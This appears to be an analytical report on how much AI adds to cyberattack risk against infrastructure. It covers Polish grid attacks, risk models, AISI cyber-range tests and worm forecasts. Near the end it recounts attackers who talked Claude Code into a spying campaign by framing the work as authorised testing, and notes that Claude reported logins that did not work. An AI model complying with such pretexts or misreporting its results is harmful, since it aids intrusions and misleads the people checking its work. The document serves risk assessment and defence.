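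In February 2024, CISA and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had been inside US infrastructure networks, including some in water and wastewater, for at least five years, positioning itself to disrupt them in a crisis. So far as anyone knows, the group has not disrupted any of them.

The best documented of the expensive cases is a set of coordinated attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, a day of cold and snow. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer incidents, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which investigators took more than three months to understand.

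At each wind or solar farm, staff could log in from the internet with just a password. Once past that login, the attackers found equipment with factory passwords and disabled it, so the grid companies could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation too, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

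The first signs of an intruder at the large plant date from March 2025. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same attackers were there throughout, but it noticed that the intruders were persistently interested in the industrial control systems. In December the attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys files. It had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. A slightly altered version failed later that day.

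The attack on the smaller plant went further. The attackers moved from a wind farm into a private mobile network that the grid company used to reach its equipment, and from there to a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. After exploring for a week, they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system on the morning of the 29th. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or power. Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers.

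CERT Polska linked the attackers to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attacks to Sandworm with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026). Britain and the EU agreed with CERT Polska in July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

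The attackers used a different wiper at the manufacturing company, and CERT Polska believes a language model probably wrote the function that overwrites files, because its style differs from the rest of the code and its comments make no sense. The function seems meant to save time by overwriting only about two-thirds of each file, but it is much slower than overwriting the whole file would be.

NotPetya, which fits neither pattern, was malware that spread by itself between Windows computers, starting from a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. BlueDot reports that it brought the shipping company Maersk to a halt for a week and caused more than $10 billion in damage, a figure usually given for all the victims together. Its makers needed skill, but not knowledge of how to run a port. They did more economic damage through ordinary office computers than the attackers in the Ukrainian,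 Polish and French cases did through industrial ones, which is a reason not to treat the need for specialised industrial knowledge as the main protection against very large losses.

### Why so many openings have led to so few disasters

Many of the systems that are easy to break into can't cause a disaster, whoever gets in. Someone who takes over the controls of one pumping station can inconvenience a few thousand people. Hammer also points out that, contrary to a common fear, an attacker who overdosed a sewage plant with disinfectant wouldn't send it straight to people's taps, because treated wastewater goes into a river or through a second full treatment before anyone drinks it. He says hackers have never caused a blackout on the American grid, seized the controls of a gas pipeline there or made anyone's tap water unsafe.

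Attackers sometimes do less damage than a system would allow, partly because few of them understand industrial equipment. The Polish attackers knew how to make controllers useless, but nothing in CERT Polska's account suggests that they could make a turbine do something dangerous. They also failed to connect to some of the smaller plant's motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. This fits Assante and Lee's view that disrupting a process is far easier than steering it. But attackers' lack of expertise protects people much less from simple attacks than from elaborate ones. The refrigeration attackers used the defrost function, which technicians use every week and which requires no knowledge of thermodynamics.

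Preparation is a separate obstacle, since even experts need time with a particular target. BlueDot says that the makers of Triton, malware found in 2017 in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, took two years. A long stay inside a network does give defenders more chances to notice, as BlueDot argues, but they often miss them. Volt Typhoon stayed for five years, and at the large Polish plant there were suspicious signs months before the wiper ran. Perhaps more importantly, a team that spends half a year inside one electricity company can't spend that time inside another, so the number of such teams limits the number of attacks.

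Human attackers stopped the turbine at the smaller Polish plant in eleven days, far less than the months that people usually cite for attacks on industrial processes. CERT Polska dates their first scan of the mobile network to 18 December, and the turbine stopped on the 29th. They were already inside the wind farm's network by the time of that scan, and had probably seen some of the same equipment elsewhere. There is no sign that AI helped them at that plant.

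Money explains much of what criminals do and don't do. A criminal earns nothing by making a tank overflow, and can usually get paid for locking the billing system without learning how the pumps work. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by SecurityWeek, that Poland's earlier incidents of this kind were financially motivated ransomware, but that in December "the motivation was just destruction." He knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country.

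But extortion works better when the victim can't operate, so criminals have some reason to attack essential services. Colonial paid its attackers $4.4 million. BlueDot also mentions a German hospital that had to turn away emergency patients because of ransomware. One of them died, although prosecutors could not show that the delay was the cause. Governments at war, or their sympathisers, don't need a profit. The lack of profit in attacking pump controls therefore deters one group of attackers but has little effect on the others.

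Fear of retaliation or arrest is the hardest of these explanations to test, because attackers rarely say why they didn't attack. Volt Typhoon's behaviour is consistent with such fear. If CISA and the FBI are right about the group's purpose, it was keeping its access for a crisis, and using that access in peacetime would have exposed it and invited a response.

The Iranian case is closer to a test. If the French attribution is correct, the unit that left slogans on American controllers in 2023 and 2024 also destroyed food in hundreds of French shops in 2026. Between those attacks, in February 2026, the US and Israel began a military campaign against Iran. Experts quoted by The Irish Times see the French attack as an escalation and a new willingness to hit European infrastructure. A government already under attack has less to fear from retaliation. The change could also have other causes, such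 as several more years of practice and a kind of equipment that is easier to do damage with. Still, it seems likely that the attackers of 2023 could have done more harm at some sites and chose not to.

The threat of punishment looks weak by comparison. In 2024, the US sanctioned two of the three men whom France now accuses. France has asked for international arrest warrants, but people who work for the Revolutionary Guard in Iran have little reason to expect arrest. The unit also works through invented groups of vigilante hackers, according to The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026). This makes it easier to deny involvement. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues in ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* that public blame without consequences shows attackers "that the cost of doing this is close to zero." Punishment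 is presumably a stronger threat to criminals who travel or who live in countries that extradite them.

Once an attack is under way, people can often switch to manual operation, as they did in Aliquippa and at the Ukrainian substations. The Polish operators rebuilt their controllers' programs within hours. US rules require gas pipeline operators to have a rehearsed plan for manual operation. Such responses don't always keep the service running (the gas company of 2020 shut down anyway), but they make long outages less likely.

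Manual intervention works only if someone is there. Cybernews' *Who’s behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that the attack on a Stockholm supermarket came at about 2 a.m. and staff noticed hours later, while some French shops saved part of their stock because managers received an alert or the attack came close to opening time. The Polish substations normally have no staff on site. Remote connections make this worse because they are installed partly to reduce staffing. Hammer writes that they let a crew of two run a plant that used to need six. Two people can run one pumping station by hand, but not nine at once, and if an attacker hits hundreds of sites in a night, many operators will have nobody to send.

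The remaining protection comes from the physical equipment and how engineers have arranged it. Wind turbines kept turning without instructions from the grid company, and the Polish grid had enough spare capacity to withstand the loss of all the affected farms. French blood banks had monitoring independent of the refrigeration controls, so when attackers targeted cold storage at three facilities in November, staff could move blood before it spoiled. At least 15 fires started at the supermarkets, which suggests that nothing independent of the controller cut the power when some units overheated.

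Attackers can also target safety equipment. At two of the Polish sites, they disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. Like the other equipment, the relays had factory logins. Triton was an attempt to compromise safety controllers. A mechanical float switch in a water tank can't be attacked this way because it has no login.

### Limits on the systems, limits on the attackers

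The case for premise 2 is strong where it concerns the weaknesses that let attackers in. People got into all of these systems without AI, except perhaps for the one clumsy function in a wiper used in Poland, and mostly through weaknesses that an auditor could have found in an afternoon. Such weaknesses are still common. Cybernews reports that the security company Forescout counted nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries, roughly sixteen times the number of sites hit in the two waves. After the Polish attacks, *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, which carries advice from CISA and the US Department of Energy, warned that default passwords are a weakness in equipment from many manufacturers.

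But anyone who says "humans can already do this" still has to explain why humans have done it so rarely, because the answer affects how much risk AI adds. Spare capacity, float switches and independent alarms limit the damage attackers can do, however skilled or numerous they are. Manual operation does too, until there are more sites in trouble than people to run them. If these safeguards were the reason the damage has been small, they would also limit a new kind of attacker, and premise 3, that AI adds little to the harms humans can already cause, would be fairly safe.

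Scarce expertise, long preparation, thin profits and fear of the consequences depend on the attackers, so they can change even when the equipment doesn't. The Iranian unit may be an example. The controllers it could reach in 2023 were hardly better defended than the ones in French supermarkets in 2026, but that year it was content to leave a message.

The attack in Poland suggests the opposite. ANSSI (2026), the French cybersecurity agency, had no doubt that the attackers intended to cut power and heating to a substantial part of the population. They had some skill and plenty of access, but they failed because security software stopped them at one plant, operators at the other responded quickly and had backups, and the grid could do without the wind farms. They may also have been less skilled than they needed to be, and we can't tell from CERT Polska's evidence how much of the failure was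 due to that and how much to the strength of the defences.

So the answer probably depends on the kind of system. A national grid has many protections that work regardless of who is attacking. A shop's freezer or a small town's pump may have had hardly any, and may have kept working mainly because nobody with the time to attack it had a reason to. Premise 2 is truest of these small systems, and a change in the number or motives of attackers would also make the most difference to them.

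## How to measure what AI adds to an existing danger

Premise 3 is, in effect, that AI adds almost no risk whenever humans could already cause the harm. Most of the literature calls this added risk marginal risk. Testing the premise requires comparing the expected harm (the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) with and without AI.

### Six questions about a threat

A widely used method for making the comparison comes from a debate about open models, which anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to know what such models add to the danger from closed models and from older technology such as web search. Their six steps work just as well for AI in general. For the invented water utility they might go like this:

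1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. A small criminal crew uses an agent to look for pump controllers that still have a factory password.
2. Establish the existing risk. People already find such controllers without AI, as they did in Aliquippa.
3. Establish the existing defences. The utility has a float switch and a crew who can run the pump by hand.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Crews with agents may reach more controllers than crews without them, or do more damage at each.
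5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. The utility could have an agent search for its own exposed controllers first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance that the manager would act on what the agent found.

People who make the existing-vulnerabilities argument usually have good evidence for step 2 and assume it settles step 4. Alarming accounts of a new model often start at step 4 and leave out step 2. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say those studies are insufficient by themselves to show added risk, but don't call them wrong.

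Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They rated the added risk from using open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically as low, because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one, attackers had long had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools. They found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because the new models made it much easier for people without expertise to produce such images of a specific person. Premise 3 would imply little added risk here, since Photoshop had made these images possible for decades.

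The low rating for vulnerability-finding dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Anyone who cites the rating today has to show that both still hold.

The measured added risk also depends on the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the test of added risk, but reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models. That comparison is right for a company deciding whether to release its next model, but it can mislead someone asking about AI as a whole. If ten successive models each raise the risk by a fifth from its previous level, every increase looks modest, but the final risk is about six times the original.

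Kapoor and colleagues limit their framework to intentional misuse and to known kinds of risk. An agent that attacks unprompted therefore falls outside it.

### Why a tenfold rise needs no new weakness

The earlier example, in which AI turned twenty capable crews into 400, covered only the number of attacks. A fuller model gives the yearly loss from one kind of attack:

yearly loss = able groups × share willing × attempts per willing group × chance of success × damage per success

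The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose that 20 groups can carry out the attack and a tenth of them are willing to. Each willing group tries once a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success causes $5 billion in losses. That makes two attempts a year and, on average, one success every five years. The table shows what happens if AI then enables another 180 groups to carry out the attack.

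| | Able groups | Share willing | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | $5bn | $1bn |
| With AI | 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | $5bn | $10bn |
| With AI and better defences | 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | $5bn | $1bn |

The added risk in the second row is $9 billion a year, again without any new vulnerability. To cancel it, defenders would have to raise the share of attempts they stop from 90% to 99%.

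This is why both sides can cite true facts. If defenders fixed every weakness that the attack depends on, the chance of success and the loss would both be zero, no matter how many groups AI had made capable of attacking. The vulnerabilities are necessary for the harm, but AI can still raise the loss through the other factors. Premise 3 holds only if AI leaves every factor roughly unchanged, or if something offsets its effect.

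The tenfold rise holds only if the newcomers are as capable as the original 20 groups, which is doubtful. If only one in fifty of their attempts succeeds, and each success causes $1 billion of damage, they add $360 million a year to the loss, or 36 per cent. AI may also help the original groups. Even with no newcomers, if AI doubled those groups' number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage from each success, the annual loss would be eight times as high.

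In the model, a year can also pass without a successful attack even when AI has added risk. With AI, 200 able groups make 20 attempts a year, and the chance that all of them fail is still about 12 per cent, compared with 81 per cent without AI. Someone who watched for only one year could easily mistake one case for the other.

### Ability without skill

In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The security expert Bruce Schneier recalls the hearing in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on his blog, Schneier on Security. He thinks the claim was partly bravado, but causing damage took skill at the time. Script kiddies could attack without that skill by running tools that other people had written and that they hardly understood themselves. Schneier argues that AI is quickly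 widening this gap between skill and ability, because a model can do the skilled work with little direction.

In the model above, this raises the number of able groups and may also raise the share that are willing. Schneier writes that any doctor could tell you how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but murderous doctors are rare because the long training also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from AI skip that training. If a fifth of the 180 newcomers are willing, instead of a tenth, the yearly loss in the example is $19 billion rather than $10 billion.

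The number of attackers matters across thousands of utilities, because many attackers can reach open controllers that a few would never get round to. One reader commented under the essay that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because the same defences stop all of them and the same holes let all of them in. That is largely right for a single controller, as the factory password showed, and a tenth intruder can't do much to a tank that is already overflowing.

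### Where attacks are expensive

AI won't help equally with every part of an attack, so it matters which parts were holding attackers back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the primary danger is that AI could sharply cut the cost of steps that used to be too slow or too difficult for most attackers. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods, and Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose similarly tracking what it costs an attacker to carry out a basket of typical attacks, such as phishing, ransomware and the use of zero-days.

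They chose the basket with the help of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They divide each attack into seven stages, from studying the target to causing the final effect. For every stage, they ask how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker needs, and how easily the attacker can repeat it against other targets. A stage where attackers tend to get stuck is a bottleneck. They would then build tests for the bottlenecks, which might compare how fast someone finishes the stage with and without the model. Finally, they would combine the savings into a single score, perhaps with more weight on the most common attacks.

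The extortionist could already write a deceptive email to the utility's bookkeeper with little effort, so a model that writes it saves them very little work. Learning enough about the plant to overflow the tank could take months, so a model that cut that time to days would be far more dangerous, even if its emails were clumsy.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of their 50 challenges and is now long out of date. Their criticism of other evaluations may be less dated. They found that evaluators concentrated on exploits and paid too little attention to other parts of an attack, especially avoiding detection.

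The method has two weaknesses. First, much of its evidence about misuse seems to come from state-backed groups that Google caught using its Gemini models, so it leaves out attackers who used other models or went undetected. Second, it estimates how much AI lowers the cost of an attack, but estimating the resulting harm also requires knowing how many people would attack at the lower cost and how much damage they would do.

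### A model of AI-enabled worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) try to estimate the damage, in money, that an AI capability could lead to through one kind of attack. They work at GovAI, a nonprofit research centre on AI governance. A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They consider worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Their main examples are WannaCry, which North Korea released, and NotPetya, which followed six weeks later.

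They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is what they call an elite exploit. This kind of exploit infects a computer without the victim clicking on anything, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives at least administrator rights, and works on more than ten million systems.

The events of 2017 come close to an experiment. The US National Security Agency had an elite exploit called EternalBlue, which its analysts reportedly spent nearly a year developing. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published it, and within eleven weeks the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had both used it. The dataset Halstead and Righetti use, which runs to 2023, contains no other major worm after 2008. By contrast, the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files now sells for about $1,000.

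But anyone could have used EternalBlue after the leak, and both worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, came from states. Even North Korea's WannaCry was full of errors. The work beyond the exploit was apparently hard enough to stop amateurs before most computers had the patch, so an AI that could only write exploits might not get them any further. However, a model that could write an exploit that good could presumably help with the rest.

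Many people would probably use such help. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was much weaker, individuals regularly released worms, some of which infected millions of computers. A few seem to have done it to prove their skill, which fits poorly with Schneier's view that acquiring a skill teaches restraint. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one attacker of each kind would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if they could.

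| Attackers | Estimated number | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Experienced teams, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

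For each class of attacker, Halstead and Righetti multiply this willingness by the chance that the class is capable. The result, *p*, is the chance that the class attacks in a given year. They then combine the five classes:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

The product in brackets is the chance that nobody attacks. Adding the five values of *p* would double-count any year in which two classes attacked. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the damage gives the expected loss from the year's first major worm. The added risk is that loss with the new AI capability minus the loss without it.

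In the following example of the model, which uses invented figures, almost all the risk AI adds comes from people who were already willing to attack but unable to. Suppose a worm would cause $10 billion in damage, and AI raises individual professionals' chance of being capable from 2 to 30 per cent. If their willingness is 85 per cent, the expected damage from them alone rises from $170 million to about $2.6 billion. If AI instead raises the capability of the strongest states from 80 to 100 per cent, expected damage rises by only $60 million, because those states are so unlikely to want a worm.

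To get estimates besides their own, Halstead and Righetti ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. In July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters replied. The survey figures in the table come from a second round the following winter, which 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts answered.

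The respondents compared two scenarios. In the first, AI improved no further. In the second, anyone could download AI models that had no safeguards, and a study had found that these models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

In the second scenario, the model gives an added expected loss of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm alone. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high as in the first scenario. Median expected losses from all such worms were two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year.

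These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Nobody can check the experts' answers against results, because the questions were about a hypothetical study. The model also uses Halstead and Righetti's own estimate of the damage, which is uncertain. They put WannaCry at about $1 billion and NotPetya at about $10 billion, but think that worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. The formula leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. In the table, estimates of a single input for criminal gangs range from 4 to 90 per cent.

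The scenario has become less hypothetical. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They didn't think AI had met their condition when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version would meet it.

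Their estimate is of little use for assessing attacks on pumps and turbines. It excludes physical damage, and they think attacks on critical infrastructure depend on a much wider range of skills than one kind of exploit requires. The estimate applies better to a port or a hospital that can't work without its office computers.

### What could keep extra attacks down

More capable attackers don't necessarily do proportionally more harm. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes several mechanisms that could shrink the effect of any new capability, including diminishing returns. Attackers pick the easiest victims first, so each further attack tends to yield less. An expert panelist it quotes has seen this with ransomware. When a cheap new exploit appears, gangs scan the internet and hit everyone who is vulnerable. After a couple of weeks they run out of victims, and attacks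 subside until the next exploit.

Attackers also spend more of their time and money on the steps that AI hasn't automated. An extortionist with a thousand stolen passwords still has to exploit the access, negotiate with the victims and launder the money. If those tasks already took up all the extortionist's time, a faster way to steal passwords changes little. The institute therefore expects the largest effect once AI can handle all the steps that limit an attack. An improvement in a single step may look impressive in a test but barely increase the number of victims.

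Some attackers already had the skills they needed. Another panel member says that states can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, and that they are usually limited by their intelligence about the target. Fear of retaliation also deters some states, and criminals have similar reasons to be careful. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million computers from 2008, never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention. Worms also aren't a good way to make money. According to Halstead and Righetti, victims paid only about $250,000 to the accounts linked to WannaCry, while North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack.

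Premise 3 may be close to true for these attackers, at least in peacetime, but it is much less convincing for people with little to lose. The Golden Gate Institute itself expects AI to matter most where it gives sophisticated methods to attackers who have few resources and don't worry about the consequences. It also notes that many small states can't yet match today's criminal gangs.

Defenders also adapt to attacks. Each attempt may reveal the attacker's method, and a zero-day loses much of its value once its victims notice it. The early worms led to broader changes. In 2003 Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule and introduced better spam filtering, which made it harder for worms to spread by email. In 2004 it changed the default update settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 per cent. Major worms by lone hackers stopped appearing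 at about that time. This is the best historical evidence that a rise in attacks can prompt defences that bring attacks back down, but in this case that happened only after several years of damage.

AI could speed up or slow down the next correction. Developers can use it to find bugs before they release a program, when attackers can't yet exploit them. But defenders have to test new tools and patches before relying on them, while an attacker loses little if an experiment fails. The institute concludes that rapid change generally favours attackers until conditions stabilise.

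For these reasons, it is doubtful that attacks directed by humans will cost trillions of dollars a year, as some people fear. Even one trillion would take a hundred attacks a year as costly as NotPetya, or ten worms that each caused $100 billion in damage. Well before losses reached that level, technology companies worth many trillions would spend heavily to protect their business, and organisations that had neglected security because attacks cost them little would start making easy fixes. Defenders can also afford longer and more expensive AI searches for vulnerabilities than most criminals can. The governments most capable of destruction on that scale have so far avoided it outside wartime. Losses of tens of billions a year are much more plausible, since they might not be large enough to force companies and other organisations to improve their defences this much.

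## What tests and recorded attacks show about AI in human hands

Halstead and Righetti had to ask people to imagine a model that gives moderately skilled hackers a great deal of help. Researchers can also test what real models do, and if attackers are getting much help from them, the number of recorded attacks should eventually rise. In 2026, models began to finish practice attacks that would take human professionals days, but the number of recorded attacks stayed fairly close to its earlier trend.

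### Attacks on practice networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, runs agents on two practice networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

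Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, but AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the IT part of the range.

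AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model got further, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. With so few runs, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower even once matters more, because no model had done it before and because the difficulty of getting from the office to the controls is what protects the pump in the invented utility.

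The ranges are easier to attack than a real network. AISI starts the agent inside the network, so it skips the first two stages of an intrusion, finding a target and getting in. Nobody is defending the network, the usual defensive tools are missing, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A range also always has a way through, while a real network may not. AISI therefore says only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended office networks by itself once someone has given it access.

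The results may be too low in another respect, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) while Mythos Preview was still making progress. An attacker with more money could let it run longer.

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks, in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It measures or estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then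 exceeded both trends.

It is hard to say how far they exceeded them. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show how much more it could do. AISI is therefore building harder ranges with active defences.

AISI doesn't sell models, so it is a more reliable source than Anthropic on how capable Mythos is. It still has some interest in the outcome, since an institute that studies a danger gains little by finding it small, but its results point in the same direction as those of METR, a nonprofit research group. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on programming tasks.

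AI has changed so quickly that older expert opinion is hard to use. In 2025 Bruce Schneier said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that early attempts to have an AI break into a network had produced results that were "not zero, but they're not great". He added that the technology would improve, and by the following spring a model could take over a practice network from start to finish. In the same article, Halstead called attacks on the most important infrastructure a very high bar. That remark has held up better, because neither practice network resembles a well-defended power grid.

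### Flaws that people had missed

To use a new vulnerability, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses these two skills separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of exploit writing into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Many of these tests give the model a description of the flaw, so it only has to write the exploit. ExploitGym, one of the larger tests, also switches off standard protections that a real computer would have, while another, ExploitBench, leaves them on.

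The evidence that AI helps people find flaws is a large rise in recorded vulnerabilities. Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations whose software Mythos Preview had helped to check. These organisations recorded about 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 as in 2025, and about 3.6 times as many in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching.

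The code library curl is a useful check because its maintainers had reportedly already examined it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them. Mythos improved on those models by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This saves defenders, and presumably attackers, much checking.

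Adevărul reports that American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP in August 2026. Their finding supports the view that other models can do this work. The NCSC then sent UK organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

These flaws were in the code, but no human attacker could use them unless some intelligence service had found them and kept them secret. They may therefore not have "existed" in the sense that the existing-vulnerabilities argument needs.

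It is more helpful to ask who would have found a flaw without AI, and when. Suppose, with invented dates, that criminals would have discovered the error in the utility's remote-login software in 2031, but find it with AI in 2026. The utility is exposed for up to five extra years. If the software's maker uses AI to find it first and the utility installs the patch, those criminals can't exploit the error.

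The curl result suggests that AI adds least where people and tools have already searched hard for flaws. Few people have searched the software in old pumps and refrigerators as carefully, so AI could plausibly find much more there. The makers of such equipment are also slower to repair it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but reported that the model had found no new classes of vulnerability. A sceptic can fairly cite this as evidence that the problem is old, but an attacker can still enter the utility through a familiar kind of programming error if its remote-login software contains one that the utility hasn't fixed.

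### Plans for attacking industrial sites

An attacker who gets into a plant's network with an exploit or a stolen password still has to know what to do there. The security company Frenos tried to measure how much AI models can help with that. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial systems, including water treatment and electricity distribution, and asked them to find weaknesses and plan attacks. Of the 16,980 tests, 13,884 covered single decisions, 2,520 covered complete plans, and 576 were simulated runs.

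Three leading commercial models produced workable plans 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of the time. The best non-American open model did so 36.2 per cent of the time, and the best American open model 5.2 per cent.

If these figures are right, models can supply some of the knowledge that attackers of industrial equipment have lacked. The figures don't show that a model could carry out the plans. Frenos says that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that the study doesn't show they can choose targets or attack without human direction. Frenos also supplied the information about each site, which an attacker at a real plant would have to collect first. In the Polish attacks, gaps in the attackers' reconnaissance probably left them without access to some of the motor drives.

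Frenos didn't name the models, so the result is hard for others to check. It also sells security for industrial sites, so a figure of 90 per cent helps its business. The large difference between commercial and open models is perhaps the study's most useful finding, because it affects which attackers can get this help.

### What the people did and what the models did

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. People picked the targets and built the system that gave Claude its instructions. They split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing authorised testing for a security firm. Claude then studied the networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen logins and sorted the data it copied. Anthropic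 estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign.

Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic named no victims and didn't publish the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. Claude also claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, so people had to check its results. A percentage of the work is hard to interpret, since one human decision about whom to attack may matter more than a thousand automated scans. Anthropic has reasons to make Claude look powerful and itself look vigilant, but the report also embarrassed the company by showing that attackers had talked its model into helping them.

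In January and February 2026, Amazon's security team followed a campaign in which one attacker of limited skill got into FortiGate firewalls, the devices that guard the entrance to many company networks. The attacker found login pages that were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second factor, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used commercial AI tools to help plan the attacks and generate commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, judged from the source code that AI had also helped write the software that explored the networks behind the firewalls. This software worked for the attacker's own purpose but failed in unusual situations. Any competent intruder could already have done all this without AI, but AI let a less skilled attacker do it.

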